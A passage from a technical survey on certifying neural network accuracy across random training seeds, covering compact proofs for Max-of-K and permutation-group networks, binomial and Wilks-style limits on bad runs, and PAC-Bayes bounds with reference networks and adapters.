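A proof that uses only such products would give the same result for both networks, if it also accounts for the network's normalisation steps. Proponents of universality can reasonably argue that many comparisons exaggerate how much networks differ, because they count harmless changes and variation from the method as differences.

However, differences remain after researchers allow for these effects, and a proof has to account for them. If a rotation explains 90% of the variance, the typical error is √0.1, or about 32%, of the typical variation in the activations. That may be accurate enough for recognising a feature but not for a worst-case bound. Reordering the heads or applying a rotation also does not change how many heads a task needs, yet that number varied from one to as many as five across the Pythia-160m runs. An argument that one head carries the answer could work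 for nearly all prompts in the run where the best head managed 99.4%. It would fail for most prompts in the run where the best head managed 23.6%, even though that run was about as accurate.

In modular addition, the algorithm a network learns can have a large effect on a bound. With 59 numbers on a single circle, a Clock network gives the correct answer a lead of 1 − cos(2π/59) ≈ 0.0057 over the nearest wrong one. In a Pizza network, the lead shrinks to about 0.00015 for the worst pairs of inputs. A proof that relied on the Clock's lead would be wrong for those pairs, although both networks follow the template of McCracken and colleagues. The template is still useful, because a program could find the frequencies in a new network's weights, identify which algorithm the network uses, and recalculate the leads.

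## Can a proof written for one network be reused on another?

Gross and colleagues developed a general method for writing proofs that a program can recalculate for each new network. They call these compact proofs because a good explanation of how a network works should make a proof about its performance shorter than a check of every input.

### A theorem and a program

Let s(w) be the accuracy of a network with weights w, averaged over a known distribution of inputs. A proof strategy pairs the program C with a theorem, Q, which people prove once for the whole architecture:

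C(w) ≤ s(w) for all w

The full proof for one network consists of Q and a record of running C on that network's weights. Q is short by comparison, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

A program that always returns 0 satisfies the theorem and takes no time, but is useless. A program that runs the network on every possible input returns the exact accuracy, but for most networks it would never finish. Any program in between has to skip some inputs or parts of the calculation, and must assume the worst about whatever it skipped. An explanation of the network limits how bad that worst case can be.

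The explanation only guides the design of C. If the explanation does not fit a network, C returns a lower number for that network, but the number is still a valid bound.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the method on Max-of-K, a task in which a network reads K numbers and outputs the largest. In the main experiment, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, giving 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible inputs. They trained small transformers with a single attention head and no other layers, using 151 seeds and 384,000 random sequences per network. The average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

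They interpreted one of these networks in detail. It produces its answer at the last position, where the head attends to all four numbers, giving larger numbers more attention, and copies what it attends to. A number 1 larger than another gets about 3.4 times as much attention, so the largest number usually dominates.

The evidence for the first step comes from a table of attention scores, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head could attend to. A singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of simpler tables, called components, each the product of one column and one row, and gives the size of each. In the largest component, the scores rise steadily with the number attended to and hardly depend on the last number. Across all 151 networks, the mean size of this component was 7,800 (standard deviation 380), while that of the next was 13 (standard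 deviation 3). The order of the four numbers also hardly mattered. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy changed from 99.92% to 99.93%.

The copying step fails for very small numbers. In the average network, attending to a number raises that number's own score the most only if the number is above about 6.6. This causes few errors, because only about one sequence in 7,000 has all four numbers below 7.

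These measurements show that the 151 networks share a mechanism more than language models do. But the measurements are averages and standard deviations, and a proof must account for each network's exact weights.

### Shorter proofs, looser bounds

The brute-force program runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. A much faster program uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. For the sequence 12, 50, 31, 20, if the network is right both when the smaller numbers before the last position are all 12s and when they are all 31s, it must also be right when they are mixed. Gross and colleagues had to prove this carefully, because a number can contribute to a wrong answer either through what the head copies from it or by drawing attention away from the largest number. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last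 and one other. The number of such combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so they call this the cubic proof.

Sub-cubic proofs avoid going through all these combinations by grouping the numbers that are at least some gap g below the largest and assuming the worst about what the head copies from them. With g = 3 this loses little, because each of those numbers gets at most about 1/41 of the attention the largest gets. The program counts a sequence as an error if it contains a smaller number that is less than g below the largest. The best gaps differ between networks and take a lot of computation to find, but the theorem holds for any choice, so the search does not count towards the length of the proof.

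The table gives the certified accuracy over the 151 networks, with standard deviations.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% ± 0.15 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% ± 0.9 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% ± 3.3 |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging | 2²¹ | 34.9% ± 8.0 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof takes 16 times fewer operations still but loses another 25 points.

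The last two rows differ only in how they add up worst cases. Suppose we want the minimum of a score f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every combination of x, y and z. We could minimise f and g separately and add the results, but the two minima may need different values of y. For example, if f is y, g is −y and y lies between 0 and 10, the sum is always 0, but the separate minima add up to −10. The better version first averages f over x and moves that average, which depends only on y, from f into g. In this example, this gives exactly 0. When the parts don't cancel completely, the result is still a valid lower limit. For the networks, this step doubled the certified accuracy with almost no extra computation.

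Neither Q nor C had to change between networks, although C had to run again on each. The certificates varied far less than Le and Cao's robustness certificates for handwritten digits. But the network that Gross and colleagues had interpreted was not typical. One sub-cubic variant certified 78.4% for it, compared with 66.1% ± 3.5 over all the seeds, and three other variants gave it certificates 1 to 5 points above average. Gross and colleagues may have partly fitted their strategies to this network while studying it. Whatever the reason, a developer who started with this network would usually have got a lower certificate on the next one.

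The strategies also worked on 604 more networks, trained on longer sequences or a larger vocabulary. With a vocabulary of the numbers 0 to 63, the cubic proof certified an average of 94.1% for sequences of five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty. Each of these proofs took less than two minutes, while brute force on sequences of twenty would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations.

None of these certificates covers a network trained from a new seed. Q guarantees that C will return a valid bound for that network, but the bound could be 95% or 0%. The 151 results are a sample of runs, so they provide only statistical evidence about which is more likely.

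### No training data and no δ

C(w) depends only on the weights, so there is no confidence level to choose, unlike with an Occam or PAC-Bayes bound, which depends on a sample of data. A developer can certify a thousand networks and deploy the best, or retrain on new data every week, without increasing the chance of a false certificate. Gross and colleagues draw a related contrast between PAC-Bayes, which they say gives statistical guarantees about the outputs of a training procedure, and their own work, which bounds the performance of particular networks.

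To prove a bound on risk directly, the developer has to specify the distribution of inputs and the right answer for each one. This is easy for Max-of-K, where every sequence is equally likely and the largest number is always well defined. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs or English text, so developers can't directly prove a bound for these tasks. Statistical bounds work for an unknown distribution because they only need independent samples from it.

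A full specification makes the result more flexible. The programs divide the inputs into groups and bound the accuracy on each, so a developer can obtain a bound for another distribution by weighting the groups differently. The new bound may be poor if that distribution puts more weight on groups where the programs bound accuracy only loosely.

If the distribution is known, a developer can also sample from it. For a typical Max-of-4 network, a test on 10,000 random sequences would give a lower limit of about 98.7% with 95% confidence, higher than the cubic proof's 95.3%. But the proof's bound is certain, and the proof also tests whether the explanation behind it accounts for the network's performance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a study of what makes a good account of a network's mechanism, describes compact proofs mainly as tests of explanations. It treats the tightness of the bound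 as a measure of the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof as a measure of the explanation's simplicity.

The certificates have one remaining gap, because Q is a theorem about exact real numbers while C and the networks run in rounded arithmetic. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the difference, but they leave this to future work.

### Small errors that multiply

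Some of the sub-cubic proofs keep only the main component of the attention scores and bound the rest. These proofs should work better for networks in which the main component is more dominant, and they did. The main component was on average 620 times as large as the second, with a standard deviation of 130. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the certified share of the true accuracy tended to be about 2.6 points higher when this ratio was 130 higher. Differences in the ratio accounted for 41% of the variance between seeds. So even when the same explanation fits all the networks, small differences in how well it fits affect their certificates.

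The trend reverses across different types of proof, where those that rely more on the explanation give looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. A shorter proof leaves out more of the network, and unless the explanation is perfect, some of what the proof leaves out affects the network's answers.

The remainder after removing the main components is small and looks like noise. In the interpreted network, it changes the difference between two attention scores in the same row by at most 1.85. The scores for neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the noise is too weak to make the head attend more to the smaller number. To find this maximum change, however, a program has to multiply four matrices, which is one of the computations that a shorter proof tries to avoid. The table shows the results of using methods that need less computation.

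| Method | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices | 1.85 |
| Combine row-by-row limits, with some multiplication | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest stretch of each matrix | 43 |
| Combine row-by-row limits, with no multiplication | 97 |
| Multiply the overall size (Frobenius norm) of each matrix | 2,732 |

For example, the four matrices can stretch a vector by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. The product is about 30, and comparing two scores adds a factor of √2, which gives 43. The true error could be that large only if the direction each matrix stretches most were also the direction the next one stretches most. In these networks the directions do not line up, but the program cannot check this without multiplying the matrices.

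The attention scores for 0 and 63 differ by about 440. With a limit of 2,732, the program could not even establish that the head attends more to 63 than to 0. The limit of 97 is usable, but proofs based on it certified an accuracy of only about 30%.

Errors can also multiply from one layer to the next. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces the blocks of a language model one at a time and limits the total effect of the replacements. Suppose that the replacement for block i has an error of at most εᵢ, and that it can stretch a difference in its input by a factor of at most Lᵢ. If eᵢ is the limit on the accumulated error before that block, then

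eᵢ₊₁ ≤ Lᵢ · eᵢ + εᵢ

With twelve blocks and an error of 0.01 in each, the total error is at most 0.12 if every L is 1. If every L is 2, the bound is about 41, although the actual error might still be tiny.

Gross and colleagues suspect that such errors often fail to build up for reasons that have no short explanation. If so, better interpretability alone would not make worst-case proofs both short and tight. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behavior, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

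### Rival explanations of the same networks

Max-of-K networks are unusually alike. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to a task on which networks vary more. Their networks learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, for example "swap the first two, then reverse the order". The 120 possible rearrangements form the symmetric group S₅, which gives 14,400 pairs to combine.

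Researchers had already proposed two explanations for such networks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued instead that each neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a certain coset, which is a set such as all the rearrangements that move object 2 to place 4.

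Wu and colleagues found that both descriptions were correct as far as they went, but did not specify how the neurons work together. In their own explanation, the network learns a set B of points that every rearrangement shuffles among themselves. For S₅ the simplest case is five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. For inputs x and y, such a circuit gives a candidate answer z the score

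score(z) = −Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′))

The sum runs over all pairs of points b and b′ in B, with at least one neuron for each pair. The matrix ρ(g) moves the points according to the rearrangement g, and a is a direction that all the neurons share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves every point in place, and the products bᵀb′ are largest when b and b′ are the same point. These products would lower the score the most, but they contribute nothing because ReLU(0) = 0. This is roughly why the right answer gets the highest score, which Wu and colleagues prove for certain types of circuit.

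The formula depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the right answer's lead over the best wrong one is the same for all 14,400 pairs. The proof uses this symmetry in four steps:

1. A person or another program labels each neuron with its points, and C builds an idealised network that follows the formula exactly.
2. C runs the idealised network on a single pair to find the right answer's lead.
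3. C limits how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. C counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit, since the real network must get them right.

As with the gaps in Max-of-K, wrong labels can only make the bound looser.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks from different random weights, and brute force showed that all of them were essentially perfect. Their program took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but the average certified accuracy was only 50.4%, because the program certified about 0% for nearly half of the 100.

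They looked for the cause and found that networks departed from the explanation in two ways. In some, the direction a differed between neurons. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of points. The 55 networks with neither fault had an average certificate of 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the other 45 must have added almost nothing to the average across all 100 networks.

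A program based on the coset explanation certified 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues caution that this does not refute the explanation, because the choices they made in turning an informal description into a program may have been too pessimistic. A vacuous bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a tight bound is strong evidence for one. Experiments that intervene on a network's neurons can instead appear to support a wrong explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not be using cosets in the proposed way, the results still pointed in the same direction as in the original experiments.

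All 100 networks had the neuron-level properties that the two earlier papers described. Those properties alone would have been strong evidence of universality, but a proof strategy based on a more complete explanation worked on only about half the networks. Comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference either. The two groups differed in whether their neurons shared a direction and covered every pair of points.

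### Larger models and less handwork

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that methods based on proof and verification still work only on small models. One reason is that people have had to write a new strategy for each task and architecture. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a single list of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The proposed program would use any crosscoder to derive a bound on its network's loss, by bounding the error in each layer and carrying it forward as *BlockCert* does.

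The program simplifies the calculation by assigning each neuron to the feature that affects it most and treating the influence of all other features as error. In a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total influence on a neuron, on average. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by about 20%. The bounds were then informative within single layers, but still vacuous for the whole model. A new network would also need its own crosscoder. If crosscoders vary with their random seeds as much as autoencoders do, two developers could get different bounds for the same network, though both would be valid.

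In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask a narrower question that verifiers can answer for real language models. They compute an upper bound on how far an autoencoder's reconstruction can be from the true activations that a sentence and its paraphrases could produce in one layer. In GPT-2, these bounds grew in later layers. The errors they found by searching for bad cases also grew, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining one autoencoder with the bound in its objective reduced the bound by about 90%. Each result covers only one model, one layer, and one sentence with its paraphrases, because the verifiers cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

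Developers can also change the network to make it easier to certify. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) modified a model of GPT-2's size by removing its normalisation steps and replacing some attention heads with short programs. A solver, which proves a claim or looks for a counterexample, could then verify a circuit that chooses the right closing quotation mark. The proof covers 1,280 specified prompts and applies to the rebuilt circuit, not the original model.

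Somani also tested whether certification still works after retraining, using a transformer with about 8,000 weights that closes quotation marks and brackets. For the first network, the solver proved that no disturbance of up to 0.01 in the final activations could change an answer on any of the 128 inputs for each task. For a second network with the same intended design, it returned "unknown" on both tasks, even with disturbances ten times smaller, although the search found no wrong answers. The problem was a custom normalisation step made of several linear pieces. The proof followed only one piece and could not continue if a disturbance crossed into another, which happened for exactly half the inputs.

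Without normalisation, the final scores are a linear function of the activations r. If u_y and u_t are the weights for the right answer y and a wrong answer t, a disturbance of at most ε in each activation cannot change the answer as long as

score(y) − score(t) > ε · Σ|u_y − u_t|

where the sum runs over the activations. The solver only has to check this inequality, and it verified a retrained network of this kind at every size of disturbance tested. The change therefore removed one reason why certification could depend on the seed. The lead on the left still varies from run to run, and a single retrained network of each kind is too few to estimate how often it would be too small.

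## How many runs must be checked to cover runs not yet trained?

A developer can estimate how often a new network's certificate will be too weak to be useful by training several networks, certifying each one and counting the weak certificates. Each run with a randomly chosen seed is an independent draw from the training procedure, and its certificate is a measurement of that draw.

### Counting good and bad runs

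Suppose the developer decides in advance to call a run bad if its certificate allows an error above some threshold b. If a fraction p of all possible runs is bad, then n independent runs are all good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When all n checked runs are good, the developer can work out the fraction of bad runs at which that result would have had a 5% chance. If the true fraction were any higher, the chance would have been less than 5%, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at most this fraction of runs is bad.

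If k of the n runs are bad, the Clopper–Pearson limit is the value of p at which there is a 5% chance of getting k or fewer bad runs. The table shows both limits.

| Runs checked | Limit on bad runs if none was bad | Limit if one was bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 151 | 2.0% | 3.1% |

Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, gives 3/n as the approximate 95% upper limit on p, the fraction of bad runs, when n is large and none of the n runs checked is bad. A limit of 1% therefore takes about 300 good runs, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Scholz also warns that the claim involves two separate risks. The fraction p is the risk that a future run is bad, while the remaining 5% is the risk that the runs already checked were misleadingly good.

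The method can also give a lower limit. In the factory example from NIST's *Confidence intervals*, four of twenty units are defective, and the 90% interval for the true defect rate is 7% to 40%. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias models are outliers, so the 95% interval for the true outlier rate is 2.5% to 55.6%.

Even this interval is only a rough guide, because van der Wal and colleagues did not fix a threshold in advance. They called a run an outlier if its accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average of the same ten runs. If five of the ten had failed equally badly, every run would have been about one standard deviation from the average, and none would have counted as an outlier. The two runs they flagged probably went wrong, since their training loss also jumped, but a fixed threshold would have made the count easier to interpret.

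### Using the worst run as the threshold

A developer who does not know in advance which threshold is realistic can use the worst of the n certificates as b. Consider the certificate value that exactly a fraction p of runs exceed. The worst of n certificates is below this value only if all n are, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The formula for p is therefore the same as before. With 59 runs, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of future runs will have a worse certificate than the worst of the 59.

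Nuclear engineers use this method, known as Wilks' formula, to set safety margins from repeated computer simulations. According to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, it is popular because it is simple and fits existing regulation. But the threshold tends to be too cautious. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a standard bell curve, where 5% of values exceed 1.645. The estimate from 59 draws was 2.313, 41% higher. A developer with 93 runs can make the same claim using the second-worst certificate instead of the worst, which helps if a single run was unusually bad.

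A simpler result covers only the next run. Before training, each of n + 1 runs of the same procedure is equally likely to turn out worst, so the last is worse than all the others with probability at most 1/(n + 1). That is 9.1% after ten runs and 0.7% after 151. For m future runs, the chance that at least one is worse than all of the first n is at most m/(n + m). A developer who checks 151 runs and then retrains every week for a year has up to a 26% chance of seeing a certificate worse than any of the first 151.

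The figure 1/(n + 1) is much lower than the limits in the table because it averages over lucky and unlucky samples. Using it as a limit on the fraction of bad runs would be a mistake, since Scholz calculates that such a limit would have only about 63% confidence.

### Combining the data and the seeds

A claim about the risk of future runs must allow for both an unlucky dataset, on which certificates may be wrong, and an unlucky choice of seeds.

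For example, take 1.2 million training examples and a procedure that limits each network's code to 100,000 bits, plus 64 bits for the seed so that one δ covers every seed. The developer trains 59 networks on this dataset, and the highest training error is 3.6%. With δ = 0.001, the Occam bound adds 17.0 points, so the worst certificate is 20.6%. The guarantee then has three parts:

1. With probability at least 99.9% over the training data, every network's risk is at most its certificate.
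2. With probability at least 95.1% over the 59 seeds, at most 5% of future runs have a certificate above 20.6%.
3. The failure probabilities add up to 0.1% + 4.9% = 5%. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of future runs on this dataset therefore have a risk above 20.6%.

The developer gives almost the whole 5% to the seeds because a smaller δ hardly changes the Occam bound. Splitting the 5% equally would require 72 runs instead of 59.

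Compact proofs have no δ, so only the seeds contribute to the failure probability. With the 151 Max-of-4 networks of Gross and colleagues, a developer could claim with 95% confidence that at most 2.0% of future runs would get a certified accuracy below the lowest of the 151. Strictly, the count should exclude the network they studied while designing the proofs, but 150 runs give almost the same limit.

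Single-draw PAC-Bayes bounds allow some runs to have a risk above their own certificate. If at most 2% of runs do, and at most 5% have a certificate above b, then up to 7% may have a risk above b.

An experiment by Sellam and colleagues shows that ignoring one source of chance can make a result look more certain than it is. They tried to reduce gender bias in BERT by training on text with swapped pronouns, either from the beginning or only at the end. They used 25 seeds for each method and measured bias on 60 occupations. Training from the beginning gave less bias on average. To see whether this could be luck, they repeatedly resampled their results and counted how often the ranking reversed. It reversed in 0.5% of samples when they resampled only the seeds, 5.3% when they resampled only the occupations, and 13.2% when they resampled both.

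### New seeds or new data

The guarantee in the example covers new seeds on the same dataset. If the developer collects new data next year, the procedure may produce bad networks more often, and the developer cannot tell from the 59 earlier runs whether it does.

To cover new data as well, each of the 59 runs needs its own fresh sample, for a total of about 71 million examples. Each future run then has its own dataset, on which the theorem may fail, so δ adds to the fraction of bad runs instead of reducing the confidence. With 95% confidence, at most 5% + 0.1% = 5.1% of future runs have a risk above b.

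Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, prove that a developer cannot avoid the need for so much data by testing more cleverly. They study black-box tests, which may train as many networks as they like and examine each one in full, but may not use a theoretical analysis of the training algorithm. The aim is to establish that the average error over datasets and seeds is below τ. Suppose there is enough data for k separate training sets, and the test wrongly approves a bad algorithm at most 5% of the time. If the loss is 0 or 1 and the worst possible predictor is always wrong, the chance of approving an algorithm with an average error of R is at most about

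0.05 · [(1 − R)/(1 − τ)]ᵏ

If an algorithm is perfect (R = 0) and the target is τ = 5%, no black-box test can approve it more than about 5.3% of the time using a single training set's worth of data. The limit reaches 100% only at about 59 training sets, the same number as in Wilks' formula. A simple test nearly achieves this limit by splitting the data into separate batches, training one network on each, and testing each network on one held-out example. Methods that reuse the data, such as cross-validation, cannot do much better without further assumptions.

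Assuming that the algorithm is stable helps only if the assumed stability is very strong. On average, removing one of the n training examples must change the loss by much less than 1/n. Networks trained on different samples then have nearly the same risk, so testing one is enough. Without such stability, the developer needs either many datasets or a theorem about the training procedure.

### What invalidates the count

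The formulas remain valid when the threshold is the worst certificate, but not when a developer searches for a favourable way of counting. Someone who examines 20 properties of 59 networks and reports only those on which all 59 did well has had 20 chances to be misled. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of error by 20 corrects for this, but raises the limit on bad runs from 5.0% to 9.7% for each property. A developer who tries 20 sets of settings and keeps the one without bad runs needs the same correction.

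Leaving out failed runs also makes the limit too low. With 50 good runs and one that crashed, the limit is 9.0%, but a developer who ignores the crash would report 5.8%. Developers sometimes rescue a failing run. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) note in *Pythia* that when the training of BLOOM, a large multilingual model, went off course, its developers returned to an earlier point and skipped the text involved. This is sensible for producing one good model, but in a sample of runs, a rescued run counts as a failure unless the rescue follows a rule that will also apply to future runs.

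A developer who changes the training procedure after certifying 59 runs must restart the count, because the old limit may no longer hold even if the change seems minor. After releasing a first version of their models, Biderman and colleagues made the batch size the same for all of them and corrected how the learning rate decreased in the two largest. They did not expect this to affect their findings much, but they retrained all the models and repeated every analysis to make sure.

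Results from small models may also fail to apply to a large one. Van der Wal and colleagues found no outliers among the 40 runs at their four smaller sizes. Even if all 40 could count as draws from one procedure, the upper limit on the outlier rate would be 7.2%, yet two of the ten runs at the next size were outliers. This could be chance, since a rate of 7.2% gives a 16% probability of two or more outliers in ten runs. It could also be a real effect of size that tests on the smaller models could not have detected.

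### The cost of repeated training

Biderman and colleagues decided against repeating their training runs because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing. Even if all 25 runs of a model had been good, the upper limit on the share of bad runs would still have been 11%. Training one model of each of their eight sizes took 136,070 GPU-hours, of which the largest model, with 12 billion weights, took 72,300 and the smallest, with 70 million, took 510. A developer could train the smallest model 59 times in less than half the GPU-hours needed to train the largest once.

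This is why the available samples of large-model training runs are small. Van der Wal and colleagues mention an earlier study that trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model from ten seeds. If none of the ten runs is bad, the upper limit on the share of bad runs is 26%.

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining because it starts from a trained model and uses far less data. Sellam and colleagues needed about 1,728 hours on specialised chips to pretrain each BERT model. Their fine-tuning experiments on each model took about 208 GPU-hours and 8 hours on the specialised chips in total, even with several learning rates and five repetitions for each of many tasks. A developer who adapts an existing model can therefore often complete 59 runs.

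The resulting claim covers only future fine-tuning of the same pretrained model. A developer who fine-tunes ten pretrained models six times each does not get 60 independent runs, because the six versions of each model may share its faults. If they always did, the developer would effectively have ten runs. The safe approach is to count each pretrained model as one run, for example by calling it bad if any of its six versions is bad.

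### Certifying the deployed network instead

A developer who has already trained the network to be deployed usually doesn't need to train 58 others, because that network's own certificate bounds its risk directly. Luo and Barber make a similar distinction between an analyst who wants to use one particular model and a researcher who recommends a method to others. The researcher's claim is about models that other people will train, so one good result is not enough to support it.

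Regulators who approve plans for future updates also need a run-level claim, and so does a company that lets thousands of customers fine-tune its model but cannot examine every result.

Developers who certify every network before deployment can still use a run-level claim for planning. They need at most 1.05 runs on average for each usable network if at most 5% of runs fail the check, but may need 1.8 if the limit is 45%. That difference matters when a run costs millions of dollars. Earlier certificates can also help detect unintended changes to the procedure. If nothing has changed, the 60th certificate has at most a 1 in 60 chance of being the worst so far, so a new worst result is a reason to check the data and software.

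## Does knowing one network shorten the description of the next?

A developer who has already trained a network could describe the next one by how it differs from the first. L(w₂ | w₁) is the number of bits needed to describe network w₂ to someone who already has w₁. If both runs learned the same mechanisms, this description might be much shorter than a full description of w₂, which would tighten the Occam bound for w₂.

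### A reference from other data

The Occam bound requires a code fixed before anyone sees the data, so it doesn't cover a code built around a w₁ trained on the same examples. Adding the bits of w₁ to the description makes the bound valid again, but the total is then just another full description of w₂.

The usual remedy is to split the data. The developer trains w₁ on part A and computes the bound on part B, which has n_B examples. The second network may train on both parts, as long as the bound uses its average loss on B alone. With probability at least 1 − δ over B, every network w then satisfies

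R(w) ≤ R̂(w, B) + √[(L(w | w₁) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n_B)]

One reference and one δ cover all later runs on these data, whatever their seeds, but the developer still has to find L(w | w₁) for each run.

In PAC-Bayes bounds, a prior built from part A plays the same role and is called a data-dependent prior. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) explains that the prior only has to be independent of the examples used to evaluate the bound, and cites experiments by Dziugaite, Pérez-Ortiz and others in which such priors gave much tighter bounds. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020), by Dziugaite and colleagues, explains that the divergence is small only if the prior more or less predicts the posterior. It also shows that some learning problems have no tight bound without a data-dependent prior.

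Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for the bound. If half go to part A, the gap for a code of the same length grows by a factor of √2. With 1.2 million examples and a 100,000-bit code, it rises from 17.0 to 24.0 percentage points. The reference therefore tightens the bound only if it cuts the code to less than half its original length. With a conditional code of 10,000 bits, for instance, the gap would be 7.6 points. More generally, if a fraction f of the data remains for the bound, the conditional code has to be shorter than f times the full one.

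A developer can avoid the split. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) allows a prior that uses all the data if the method that chooses it is differentially private, meaning that no single example can change the outcome much. According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), this requires only a small modification of the bound. However, ordinary training is not differentially private, so the developer would have to train the reference with a method that is. A developer who retrains every month can more easily use last month's network as the reference, because it cannot depend on this month's data. The bound can then use all the new examples, but none of the old ones.

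### Reordering the neurons

Two separately trained networks may look unrelated even if they are nearly the same, because the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Let W₁ be the layer's incoming weights, b its biases, W₂ its outgoing weights, and P a matrix that reorders its neurons. Replacing W₁ by PW₁, b by Pb and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ leaves the network's output unchanged.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth et al., 2022) describes a way to undo such differences. Its weight-matching method looks for the reordering of one network's units that maximizes the sum of products of corresponding weights in the two networks. Finding the best order for all layers together is hard. If the other layers stay fixed, ordering one layer is a linear assignment problem, which means pairing each unit in one network with a different unit in the other, and computers solve such problems quickly. The method therefore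 reorders one layer at a time, going through the layers in random order until nothing changes. It uses no data, and Ainsworth and colleagues found it surprisingly competitive with methods that do.

A layer with 4,096 neurons has 4,096! possible orders, so specifying one takes log₂(4,096!) ≈ 43,000 bits. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix at 4 bits per weight takes 67 million bits, so the order accounts for less than 0.1% of it. Pooling N equally likely descriptions of the same behaviour, as Eamaz and Soltanalian do, saves log₂ N bits, so a bound can gain at most about 43,000 bits from this layer's ordering symmetry alone. They note that Beck and Ochs, in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025), use such output-preserving transformations to improve PAC-Bayes bounds. These savings matter most when the rest of the description is already short, as in Dziugaite and Roy's digit classifier, where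 the saving from the orderings was up to 63% of the divergence.

For large networks, the main benefit of knowing the order is that it makes the reference usable. Suppose that the weights of two matched networks are normally distributed with correlation ρ. Knowing the first network then saves about

½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)) bits per weight

The saving is 0.2 bits for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.2 bits for 0.9. The correlation would have to be about 0.97 to halve a 4-bit code, which would make up for using half the data for the reference network. If 80% of the data remained for the bound, a correlation of 0.82 would be enough.

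We can't assume correlations that high. *Model Merging* (2026) discusses the conjecture that, after reordering, most trained networks lie in one common basin, a region of weights with low loss. Averaging two matched networks then often gives a network that performs about as well as either. But two networks in the same basin can still be far apart, and the code length depends on the distance between them. In McCann's bracket-tracking networks, the weights differed greatly even under the best alignment. If, as McCann proposes, networks trained from different seeds differ mainly by a rotation, the alignment would also take more bits to describe, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free numbers, although all the layers can share one rotation.

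A code based on mechanisms instead of weights could be far shorter. For clock-face addition with 59 numbers, someone who already knows the template of McCracken and colleagues needs only 17 bits to learn which five frequencies a new network uses. The strengths and phases of the waves would take more bits. This code would describe an idealised network, so the developer would have to add the rate at which the trained network's outputs differ from those of the idealised one. Nobody has a template complete enough to try this outside such small tasks.

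### Models adapted from one base

A reference network already works well when developers adapt a pretrained model. The base model is fixed before the new data arrive, so only the change has to be encoded. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* requires the base to be independent of the examples used for the bound, but allows it to depend on the distribution they come from. A model that has learned to recognise unsafe text can therefore serve as the reference for a new safety classifier.

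The change can be tiny. An adapter is a small set of trainable numbers that modifies the frozen weights of a base model. In TinyLoRA, a weight matrix W₀ becomes

W = W₀ + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Training changes only the u numbers v₁, …, v_u. U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition of W₀, and anyone can regenerate the random matrices P from a seed. Lamb, Torr and Rudner shared one set of these numbers among all the matrices in each layer of the judges. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so with one 2-bit number per layer and one shared 16-bit scale, the adapter's weights and scale take 80 bits.

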